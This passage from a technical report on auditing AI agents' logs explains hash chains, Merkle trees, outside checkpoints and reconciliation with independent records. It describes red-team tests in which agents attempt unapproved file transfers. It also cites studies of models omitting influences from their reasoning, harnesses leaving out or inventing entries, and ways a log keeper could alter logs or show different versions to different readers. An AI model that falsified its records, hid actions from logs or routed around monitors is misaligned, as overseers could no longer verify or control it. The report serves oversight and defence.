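| 2 Mar, 14:07:02.110 | Agent's transcript | Send tool called; destination files.example.net; file fingerprint 7c1e |
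| 2 Mar, 14:07:02.180 | Permission server | No permission covers this destination and file |
| 2 Mar, 14:07:02.190 | Gate | Policy N-4 applied; decision: blocked |
| 2 Mar, 14:07:02.300 | Agent's transcript | Send tool returned an error |
| 2 Mar, 14:07:05 | Monitor | Verdict: attempted transfer without approval; alert A-52 |
| 2 Mar, 14:09:40 | Alerting system | On-call engineer opens A-52, confirms that it belongs to the test and lets the run continue |
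| 2 Mar, 14:10:00 | Network gateway (another team) | No connection from the cluster to files.example.net since 14:05 |

The entries from 14:06:58 onwards share the identifier "attempt 118", and the configuration number links the earlier entries to the same attempt. From these records, an auditor can establish that the attempt took place, that N-4 forbade it, that the gate blocked it within a tenth of a second and that no data reached the destination. The waiver shows that the content filter was off with permission.

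If the gate's entry lacked one field, the word "blocked", the auditor could still use the eleven entries to show that nobody had approved the transfer and that nothing left the cluster, but couldn't determine whether the control system had stopped this attempt. The transcript shows only an error, which the agent would also have received if the send tool had crashed. A crash would also explain why the gateway recorded no connection. The monitor detected the attempt, but nobody ended the run, so the developer can't rely on having detected and stopped it.

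If the gate's software never records its decisions, the records of all 200 attempts will have the same gap. People might not notice during an ordinary week, because the gate would still block transfers.

### What the standards ask for

Several bodies are writing standards or guidance on logging for AI, and they are at different stages.

The international standard for AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The final draft followed in the spring, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and supports the record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act. It refers to the international standard and adds further kinds of events to log.

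| Document | Status in September 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, at ISO's stage 50.20 since 28 August | Common logging capabilities and an information model for events in AI systems |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18229-1 | Draft, under approval after going out for comment in May | Events that help analyse hazards, reveal substantial modifications, or support monitoring after release |
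| AIMS, successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Version 00 of an IETF working-group draft; work in progress | Seven minimum fields, including the agent's identity, the requested action, the authorisation decision and a correlation identifier |
| The Singapore guidance on auditability | Published in July; not binding | Inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning text |

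The two formal standards apply to all kinds of AI systems. They may well give auditors a common vocabulary, but a developer of agents must still decide which actions and arguments matter in its own system.

The AIMS fields are closer to what an auditor of agents needs. IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) lists some of the fields in the earlier draft, which also included the person or system the agent acts for, the resource it wants to use, and the time. But Zhao points out that the AIMS minimum omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log that meets this minimum could record that an agent had permission to send an email but omit the recipient.

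The Singapore guidance calls for logging parameters and outcomes. It also makes whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent. It doesn't list approvals and waivers among the things to log, so a developer would have to combine it with a scheme like that of Ojewale and colleagues.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a much more detailed format, with eleven mandatory fields, one of which has a value for blocked actions. The document is an individual submission by someone at a security company and has no formal standing at the IETF. To protect privacy, the format stores tool arguments only as fingerprints. An auditor can check whether a file went to a suspected address if the other arguments are known, but can't read from the log which addresses the agent used. This is a serious limitation for a policy about outside addresses.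 The format also makes the model's identifier optional.

These documents tell developers what to record, but an outsider also needs to know what a given developer does record. Nian and colleagues propose a one-page *Auditability Card* for this, with six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run do the records cover?
- Which policies can software check from the records?
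- How much of the chain of responsibility do they show?
- What protects them from modification?
- What happens if logs are missing?

They fill in a card for Aegis as an example and disclose on it that the tool cannot recover missing logs on its own. Zhao recommends publishing the card next to any claim about an agent. A completed card is still a self-report, but an assessor can check each answer by asking for the record cited.

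### Reasoning text as evidence

A transcript usually includes reasoning text, the notes a model generates as it works towards its next step. The Singapore guidance asks developers to keep this text, including plans the agent rejected and how information it looked up influenced it. Reasoning text can save an investigator days. For example, if it mentions a server just before an unexplained transfer, the investigator knows which log to request next.

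But the model under investigation produces this text, and experiments have shown that it can leave out what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)", and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced these models, and the rates may be different for newer ones, but an auditor has no reason to assume that the text is complete.

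If a transcript describes a plan to break a rule, the auditor has a strong lead and can check the other logs to see whether the agent carried it out. A developer that finds no such plan has very little evidence that no agent tried anything, because transcripts are the weakest of its records.

### What recording costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Nian and colleagues report that, over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. This includes the time to check the call against the policy and produce a protected record of it. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce each response, so the median delay adds less than 1%. Over a task with 500 tool calls, it adds about four seconds.

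The team measured its own tool, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test on a large commercial system. Besides adding a delay, Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If that rate carried over to a run with half a million calls, about 6,000 would be blocked or wait for a person. A developer could avoid these interruptions by keeping the records without the gate.

Storage is cheap if the records are compact. In Sharif's format, entries should be no larger than 64 kilobytes. Even if every entry were that large, half a million would take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Full transcripts and files are much bigger, but the log can store a fingerprint of each one and a pointer to it.

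Finding the relevant records is a bigger problem. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of records, which no one can read without software to filter them. Full records can also contain personal data. They therefore recommend recording facts about a message rather than its text, and Zhao would limit the independent record to the fields that the decision rule needs.

A sample of action records isn't enough to support a claim about every attempt, although engineers often keep only a sample to save money when measuring a system's speed. If a developer keeps a random 10% of its action records, a successful breach that took a single action has a 90% chance of leaving no trace in them. Even a breach that took 20 separate actions has a 12% chance of being missed entirely.

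The developer can instead record only a few essential fields for every action. To reduce reading, reviewers can also examine a sample of the complete log and go back for the rest if something looks wrong.

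## Making later changes to the log detectable

A developer that records every action, decision and alert can still change the log later. In the March example, the verdict on attempt 118 depended on the word "blocked" in the gate's entry. Someone with administrator rights could add that word afterwards, and an ordinary log file would look the same as if the gate had written it at the time.

Cryptography can't prevent someone from altering or deleting log entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) aims instead to ensure that nobody can alter or destroy old entries undetected. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* explains that preventing deletion takes storage that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. It mentions that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer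 for this reason. A log is *tamper-evident* if changes to it can be detected, and the AIMS draft requires logs to be tamper-evident. Some companies advertise "tamper-proof" logs, but Zhao thinks no evidence could establish that claim.

### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprints in the March records are *hashes*. A hash function is a calculation that turns any file or message into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whatever the input's length. The same input always gives the same hash, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If someone changes "allowed" to "blocked", the hash changes completely, and they can't restore the original hash by changing other words.

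Hashing each entry separately would not reveal that an entry had disappeared or moved. A *hash chain* solves this by including the previous hash in each calculation:

> *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ᵢ)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. The gate joins that value to entry 1 and hashes the result to get *h*₁, then joins *h*₁ to entry 2 and hashes again to get *h*₂. The hash for entry 118 depends on all 118 entries and their order.

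An auditor checks the log by repeating the calculation from the start. If someone has altered entry 40, the result no longer matches the stored *h*₄₀. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a routine that finds the first break and identifies it as a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry, or an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

### What a signature adds

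Computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who alters entry 40 can also recalculate every hash from *h*₄₀ onwards. The altered log will then pass the check.

A digital signature makes this harder. The writer of the log has two linked long numbers, called keys. It signs each hash with the private key and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. An intruder without the private key can still alter entries but can't sign the new hashes. The signature also identifies the writer, provided nobody else has had the private key.

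The developer usually has the signing key, so it can alter an entry, recalculate the chain and sign everything again. In Zhao's constructed email case, the agent's log has a valid chain and valid signatures, but it lists three emails and the mail gateway shows four. Passing the check means only that the entries supplied agree with one another and with the key, so somebody could still have rewritten the whole chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that readers of any log a company keeps on its own systems still have to trust the company.

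### Checkpoints held by another party

The developer can fix this by giving the latest hash to someone else. Suppose that at noon on 2 March the developer sends *h*₅₀₀₀ to an outside auditor. If anyone later changes any of the first 5,000 entries, the recalculated hash won't match the auditor's copy, even if the person making the change has every key the developer owns. The auditor's copy, called a *checkpoint*, takes up 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the log's contents.

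The holder can be a timestamping service instead of an auditor. Such a service signs a hash together with the time, under the internet standard RFC 3161. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes sending regular checkpoints of an agent's log to these services. It notes that timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a legal presumption of integrity in the European Union. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results so far.

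A timestamp alone proves that a hash existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A developer could keep two versions of its log, have both timestamped every hour, and later produce whichever it preferred. The holder needs to keep the checkpoints as a single numbered series for each log, or publish them, so that a second version would be visible.

### Forward integrity

A different technique protects old entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine and finds its keys. Bellare and Yee named the property *forward integrity* in 1997. In the method of Schneier and Kelsey, the logging machine first shares a secret key, *A*₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. After that, it does the following for each entry:

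1. It uses the current key to compute a short authentication code for the latest hash in the chain.
2. It hashes the key to produce the next one: *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ).
3. It destroys the old key.

Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out the earlier ones. He can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid codes. The trusted machine can compute every key from *A*₀, so it will detect the tampering the next time it is in contact with the compromised machine. The codes don't protect entries that the compromised machine writes after the break-in, because the intruder has the keys for them.

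Anyone who can verify the codes with this method also has the secret needed to forge them, which is a problem for outside checking. Holt and Seamons (2005) showed in *Logcrypt* how to let the public verify a log without giving them the ability to write one.

Forward integrity helps when an agent or outsider gains control of a logging machine on the second day of an attack, because the first day's entries remain good evidence. It offers little protection against the developer, which can keep a copy of the first secret key and derive all the others. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore treat the log's keeper as untrusted from the start, rather than as honest until someone breaks in. This is the right assumption when a developer reports on its own safeguards.

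### Proving that one entry is in the log

To verify a single entry in a hash chain, an outsider with only a checkpoint needs every hash between that entry and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this would average 40 million hashes in a log of 80 million events, while their own design needs about 3 kilobytes of data for the same check.

It uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a toy rule: multiply the left number by 3, add the right number and keep the last two digits. For the first two entries, 3 × 41 + 7 = 130, which gives 30.

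| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Hashes of entries 1 to 8 | 41, 07, 86, 23, 59, 12, 94, 66 |
| Pairs | 30, 81, 89, 48 |
| Groups of four | 71, 15 |
| Root | 28 |

Say that entry 3 is the gate's decision to block attempt 118, and the auditor holds the root, 28, as a checkpoint. The developer supplies entry 3 and three numbers from the tree: 23, 30 and 15. These three numbers are the *inclusion proof*. The auditor hashes the entry to get 86 and works upwards:

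- 3 × 86 + 23 = 281, which gives 81
- 3 × 30 + 81 = 171, which gives 71
- 3 × 71 + 15 = 228, which gives 28

The result matches the checkpoint, so this entry was in the log when the auditor received the root. If the developer had altered the entry so that its hash became 85, the same steps would have produced 19 instead of 28. Anyone could find other numbers that lead to 28 under the toy rule, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with SHA-256.

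An auditor can check one entry in a log of eight without seeing the other seven. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could process 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

### Different versions for different readers

Anyone who holds an old checkpoint also needs to know that the developer has only added to the log since then. The developer can show this with a *consistency proof*. Suppose an auditor received the root, 71, when the log had four entries, and now receives the eight-entry root, 28. The developer supplies one more number, 15. The auditor calculates 3 × 71 + 15 = 228, keeps the last two digits and gets 28, which shows that the first four entries are unchanged. The proof takes more numbers if the old log ended partway through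 a group. If the old log had six entries, the developer would supply 71, 89 and 48. The first two reproduce the old root, 02, and all three together produce 28. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the proof for a log of a million entries would need at most about 40 hashes.

Consistency proofs can't protect readers who never talk to each other. A developer could keep two logs that are identical until the attack and differ afterwards, and send one log's roots to a regulator and the other's to a customer. Each log would pass every test, because each is consistent with its own past. The regulator and the customer would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers share checkpoints with each other or that the log's keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones. They also warn that a keeper who knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can tamper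 with the entries it covers.

The internet already relies on such logs. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate from a company that vouches for the site. An impostor with a wrongly issued certificate could pass as the bank. A scheme called Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees. According to *Right to History* (2026), the scheme now protects billions of certificates, and engineers have extended the approach to encryption keys and software packages.

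This is strong evidence that the technique works on a large scale, but the precedent only partly fits AI developers. Certificates are public, and a bank has good reason to search the logs for certificates it never requested. A developer's control log is mostly confidential, so the outsiders who might recognise a false entry can't see it. The developer could still publish only the roots, which would prevent it from showing different logs to different readers. Some designs for agents already have the necessary parts. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the record of each run with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log.

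### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working system for agents that combines most of these techniques, and reports measurements of each part. For every action, the recorder stores what the model proposed, which rules the guardrails applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent consulted, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task to it. It leaves out reasoning text, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

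The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then joins each tree's root, *M*, to the result for the previous batch:

> *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

If a whole batch disappears, the next one no longer matches the one before it. Finally, the system sends each *R* to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single party can easily change.

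To test it, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two. They repeated the test as they added each layer:

| Version | Edited or deleted entries detected | Reordered entries detected | Second version of the log detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 0% |
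| With checkpoints on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. A second version of the log went undetected until there was an outside checkpoint to compare it with. These percentages mostly follow from the mathematics, so the test is better evidence that the program works than that the techniques work.

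The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log, although events that completed a batch took about 30 milliseconds. Each event needed 512 bytes instead of 272, so half a million tool calls would take up 256 megabytes. Nearly all the measurements come from artificial workloads on one computer. The team also replayed recordings of a real coding agent, but these contained only 38 events.

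### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Cost is no longer much of an objection. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that recording a checkpoint for every 100 events in a log of 100,000 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

The paper's main argument for a blockchain is that two organisations disputing an agent's action can both consult a public ledger, even if they never planned to or agreed on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. The paper reports that only the version with a blockchain let a neutral outsider verify the log, but it tested no other kind of outside checkpoint. It also concedes that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already chosen an auditor.

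A developer that expects to make public claims about its safeguards can choose where to record the log's hashes before any attack. If it uses a blockchain, it will still need other arrangements. Readers need to know which account is the developer's, because otherwise it could publish a second version of the log from another account. Someone also has to keep the log entries themselves, since the blockchain contains only hashes.

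The remaining advantage of a blockchain is protection against a checkpoint holder who colludes with the developer, goes out of business or loses the records. Two unrelated holders would provide most of that protection, so a blockchain adds little for this purpose.

### Where the protection fails

Hashes, signatures and checkpoints preserve false entries just as well as true ones. If a faulty gate lets a transfer through but logs it as "blocked", the entry will have a valid hash and signature and will pass every later integrity check. Readers may even trust the entry more than they should because it passes. To find the error, an auditor needs a record written by another system, such as the network gateway. These techniques also do not reveal events that nobody logged.

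The risk is greater if an agent can write to the developer's log storage. An auditor then can't tell which entries came from the gate or monitor and which from the agent, unless each component signs its entries with a key the agent can't reach. A break in the hash chain shows that entries are missing but not what they contained. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

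The simplest precaution is to send a copy of each entry to a separate machine immediately. Schneier and Kelsey developed their method for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need it. Most data centres have such connections.

Someone who steals a signing key can produce new entries that look genuine and rewrite old ones as far back as the last checkpoint. The developer could also use the theft to dismiss an embarrassing entry as a forgery, though a checkpoint that included the entry before the theft would disprove that. The developer should therefore log when it issued and cancelled each key. If a thief had the key from Thursday to Monday, signatures from those days prove very little on their own.

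Checkpoints can also be too far apart. Until the next one, anyone with the keys can rewrite whatever the log has gained since the last. The research cluster in the March example handled 412 actions in a minute. If it kept up that rate and logged one entry per action, the exposure would be:

| Checkpoints | Longest stretch open to rewriting | Entries in that stretch | Chance that a ten-minute breach falls entirely between two checkpoints |
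|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 1 minute | 412 | 0% |
| Hourly | 60 minutes | 24,720 | 83% |
| Daily | 24 hours | 593,280 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the breach is equally likely to start at any time. With daily checkpoints at midnight, a breach at one in the morning leaves staff 23 hours to find out what happened and alter the log before anyone outside has a hash of it. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness in his design and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that also signs the records. Shorter intervals need hardly any storage, since a year of checkpoints taken every minute comes to about 17 megabytes.

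Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator could delay checkpoints on purpose, and that somebody has to watch for this. Delays can also be innocent. If the developer cuts the cluster's outside connections for six hours during an attack, the checkpoints may be blocked too, leaving about 148,000 entries open to rewriting. The holder should record when each checkpoint arrives, so an auditor knows which entries went unprotected and for how long.

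## Showing that nothing is missing from the log

A log can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. SWE-agent is a widely used program that lets an AI model work on software tasks. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran it unmodified 28 times with the same model and compared its records with a log they kept outside the program. Of the 412 tool calls the model made, 37 (9%) were missing from SWE-agent's records. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of these missing calls, usually because the model sent several at once. It then prompted the model to try again, but saved neither the calls nor the rejections.

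Nobody had tampered with these records, so a hash chain over them would have passed every check. An auditor who wants to know whether safeguards held has to count refused calls as well as successful ones, even though a refused call may do no harm.

Hash chains and checkpoints protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, but not its *completeness*. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives every event. An auditor also can't measure completeness from the log alone. Calculating the action coverage that Nian and colleagues propose requires a count of the actions from another source.

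### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that a log written only by the agent and its team can never establish that every action followed the rules. The argument has six steps:

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and can leave actions out.
2. Suppose that the agent sent two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid permissions, and that the log lists both. The claim that every email had a permission is true.
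3. In another possible history, the agent also sent email *c* without a permission, and the log omits it. The claim is now false, but the log is identical.
4. An auditor's decision rule that reads only this log has to return the same verdict in both histories, because it has the same information.
5. A *sound* rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Here, "supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other.
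6. The only verdict left is "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any self-written log that shows no violation, however long or orderly, because one more email could always have been sent and left out of the log. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, since they cover only the entries the audited party chose to write, and those are the same in both histories.

A mail gateway run by another team would list *c* in only one of the two histories. If the permission server's log is complete and contains no permission for *c*, the auditor can return "contradicted".

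### Where the assumptions could fail

Zhao's proof uses a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the permission server, are assumed to be outside the audited party's control and to record accurately whatever passes through them. The model also assumes that any approval the permission server records from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

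The assumption that the agent doesn't invent log entries is too generous, since the incidents METR documented include fabricated results. Without it, even more histories could have produced the same entries, so a log the agent writes itself still can't justify a finding of "supported". Dropping the assumption also weakens some findings against the developer, because an action that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

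The accuracy of the independent writers matters more because an auditor can't return "supported" without them. Dai and colleagues tested a case where the software running an agent reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. Their outside log of messages to the model accurately copied the false results. A separate log of how each program ended revealed the misreporting in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. A gateway can likewise accurately record a message whose content is false.

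Whether a writer is independent also depends on who is under audit. In Zhao's email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the permission server. That is enough for a customer who distrusts the agent or the team behind it, but not for someone checking the whole company, because all of these teams answer to the same management.

Dai and colleagues likewise assumed that whoever ran their test environment was honest. They could check this for one set of runs, because the model's supplier had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched their log exactly. But a developer that runs agents on its own models has no separate supplier, so it would need an outside party to keep one of the records, or at least to receive checkpoints of it as events happen.

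One could also object that the proof sets too high a standard, since a sound rule must never be wrong, while accountants offer only reasonable assurance. An auditor who would settle for "probably complete" could plant a hundred harmless actions and check whether they all appear in the agent's log. If they did, that would be fair evidence that the logging software works, but much weaker evidence that no agent or employee is leaving out just the actions that break the rules.

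### An experiment with a second log

An agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually also writes the record of the run. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company reached the same result for 15 of the 16 and rated the other as partly meeting this standard.

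In the experiment that Zhao cites, researchers made a harness called aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement that the model had never made. Aider's hash chain over its record passed the check in all 28 runs, because aider had computed the hashes from the false record. A log kept outside aider revealed all 28 falsehoods.

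Separate software wrote the outside log at two points that no harness can avoid. It recorded every message to and from the model, and every program the agent started or file it changed. Fixed rules then compared the outside log with aider's record. Anything only in the outside log counted as an omission, and anything only in aider's record counted as an invention or a change.

The perfect score is not a good guide to performance in practice, since the researchers had created the falsehoods and knew what to look for. They followed it with harder tests on other records, in which they removed, changed or added one item per record:

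| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False records that aider wrote as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records of runs with a second model, each read on its own | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Records of runs with a third model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the middle row makes the comparison look more accurate than it is. The rules exempt some text that a harness legitimately writes itself, and the team added several of these exemptions after reading the records in that row. With only the exemptions named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 unaltered records. The last row is therefore the most convincing. The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. The model found a gap, but after a one-line repair, all 50 of its attempts in the next round failed.

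Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second log. An AI model that read only the harness's records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked the first model whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

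The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, much smaller and shorter than a multi-day attack involving hundreds of agents. Delay and storage are unlikely to be the obstacle on a larger scale. The relay that recorded the messages added about a millisecond per call, and the outside log took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly because it saved repeated copies of them.

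### Recording at a point that every action must pass

Zhao recommends routing important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and having that component write its own record. The component could be a permission server, a gateway or the system that receives the action.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the system must store a record of an action before the action can run. Every action that goes through the system therefore has an entry, but the agents have to stop whenever the storage fails. Because the system writes the entry beforehand, the auditor also needs another record to find out how the action ended.

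The auditor then reconciles the agent's log with the independent record in both directions, looking for each entry of one in the other:

| Agent's log | Independent record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Entry | The action took place, and the auditor can check it against the policy |
| No entry | Entry | The log lost the entry, the agent acted outside its logged path, or someone else used its account |
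| Entry | No entry | The action failed on the way, the entry is false, the gateway lost its record, or the action took another route |
| No entry | No entry | Nothing happened, or both records missed it |

In Zhao's email case, only the gateway recorded the fourth email, and the permission server has no permission for it. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent broke the policy, because a person may have sent the email from the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one.

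Most mismatches are harmless. Dai and colleagues compared 140 unaltered records with the outside log and found differences in 82, but only 4 would have misled a reader. The rest were mostly bookkeeping, such as a long output that the harness had shortened. Before an attack, a developer should write rules for setting such differences aside. Otherwise, its staff could explain away an inconvenient mismatch along with the harmless ones.

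Reconciliation can't reveal an action that is in neither record, so the developer also has to show that no action can avoid the gateway. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues put the harness in a closed network whose only exit was the relay that recorded its messages. No connection by any other route succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Closing off every other route is much harder at a large company, where agents run in many systems and reach the outside by many routes. CNA reported in October 2026 that outside reviewers had estimated that about 75% to 94% of one type of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, though this range is very uncertain (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*).

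### Numbered entries, signals and declared outages

A developer can make some losses visible within a single log by numbering the entries. If the gate's entries skip from 1,205 to 1,207, the auditor knows that one is missing. Each writer needs its own series, as in the outside log that Dai and colleagues built, so that a gap also shows whose entry is missing.

Shared identifiers can likewise reveal gaps across several logs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* links the records of each decision so an auditor can tell which are missing. For example, if the permission server refused a request and the gate has no entry with the same identifier, the auditor knows to ask for the gate's record.

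Neither method can reveal an action that never received a number or an identifier. Numbering also cannot reveal that entries are missing from the end of a log, because the remaining numbers still run without a gap.

Regular "still running" signals, like the monitor's status entries, can solve this second problem if each one includes the latest entry number and goes to another party. If the signal at 14:10 gives the latest number as 5,212 but the log the auditor receives ends at 5,162, fifty entries are missing. With a signal every minute, a loss at the end of the log can go unnoticed only if it is limited to entries written since the last signal.

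When the signals stop, the developer should declare an outage and record when it began and ended, what caused it, and which other records cover the same period. It should declare planned outages before they start. In Zhao's email case, an hour of permissions was lost in the storage migration. A declaration would have warned the auditor not to assume that nobody approved anything in that hour, though it wouldn't have restored the lost records.

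The developer can't dismiss a twenty-minute logging outage during a three-day attack window, even though it is less than half a percent of the total time, because the attacker may have caused the outage or waited for it. Unless another independent record covers those twenty minutes, no one can determine whether the safeguards held throughout the window.

### The three unmatched attempts in March

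In the March test, 197 of the testers' 200 attempts matched an entry in the control log. Suppose the other three were attempts 41, 126 and 173, and that the auditor now has the agents' transcripts and a control log with numbered entries. The three cases turn out to be different:

| Attempt | What the records show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The testers listed it, but the transcript contains no call to the send tool | The log of the testers' own program, which would show whether it crashed before making the attempt |
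| 126 | The transcript contains the call, but the control log has no entry and no gap in its numbering | The network gateway's log, which would show whether the gateway refused the connection or let the file through |
| 173 | The transcript contains the call, and the control log skips a number at that point | A copy of the missing entry on another machine, which would show whether the gate blocked the transfer |

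If the testers' program crashed, attempt 41 never took place and is not counted. If the gateway refused the connection, attempt 126 would count as blocked, since the gateway is one of the developer's safeguards. If the gateway let the file through, the auditor would have to find out whether the control system detected the transfer and stopped it within ten minutes. If it didn't, the attempt contradicts the claim.

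Attempt 173 is the hardest to settle if no copy of its log entry survives. The receiving server's log could still prove that the file arrived. If that log is complete and shows no file, no data reached the server, but the auditor can't tell whether the control system stopped the transfer or the send tool crashed. The auditor could then neither confirm nor refute the claim that the safeguards held against every attempt, even with the other 199 accounted for.

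### Estimating what two logs both missed

In a real attack, the auditor has no list of attempts to start from, but can use two independent logs of the same events to estimate how many events both logs missed. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) traces this method, now common in ecology, to counts of fish in closed reservoirs.

Suppose that during an attack, the network gateway records 190 outgoing connections and a sensor on the cluster's machines records 180. The auditor finds 171 connections in both logs, so together they contain 190 + 180 − 171 = 199 different connections. The sensor recorded 171 of the gateway's 190, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all connections, its 180 are 90% of the total, and the total is 200:

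> *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 190 × 180 / 171 = 200

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of connections in each log and *m* is the number in both. The estimated total is 200, one more than the 199 seen. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives a formula for estimating the missing number directly. The gateway alone recorded 19 connections, the sensor alone recorded 9, and both recorded 171, so the estimated number missing is 19 × 9 / 171 = 1. Chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about one connection, so the logs could easily have missed none or three.

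The calculation depends on four assumptions, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out for the general method. Applied to the two logs, they are:

- Both logs cover the same set of connections.
- The auditor matches the entries correctly.
- Every connection has the same chance of appearing in a given log, and that chance is above zero.
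- Whether a connection appears in one log doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other.

The auditor can check the first two assumptions. Matching errors affect the estimate, which would rise to 206 if the auditor failed to recognise five of the 171 matches. The other two are harder to justify, even without an attacker. For instance, if both sensors tend to miss very brief connections, the estimate will be too low.

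An attacker who avoids both sensors defeats the method. Suppose another 20 connections took a route that neither sensor covers. As in Zhao's proof, two different histories would leave the same records. The logs would still contain 190 and 180 connections, with 171 in common, and the estimate would still be 200, although the true total was 220.

The estimate is still useful for finding ordinary faults. If only 120 connections had appeared in both logs, the estimated total would have been 285, compared with 250 seen. That would strongly suggest that the sensors were missing a lot or that the auditor had matched the entries badly. But even an estimate of zero missed connections can't support the claim that the safeguards held, because the estimate covers only the kinds of connection that the sensors had some chance of recording.

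## Recording that the emergency ended and normal rules returned

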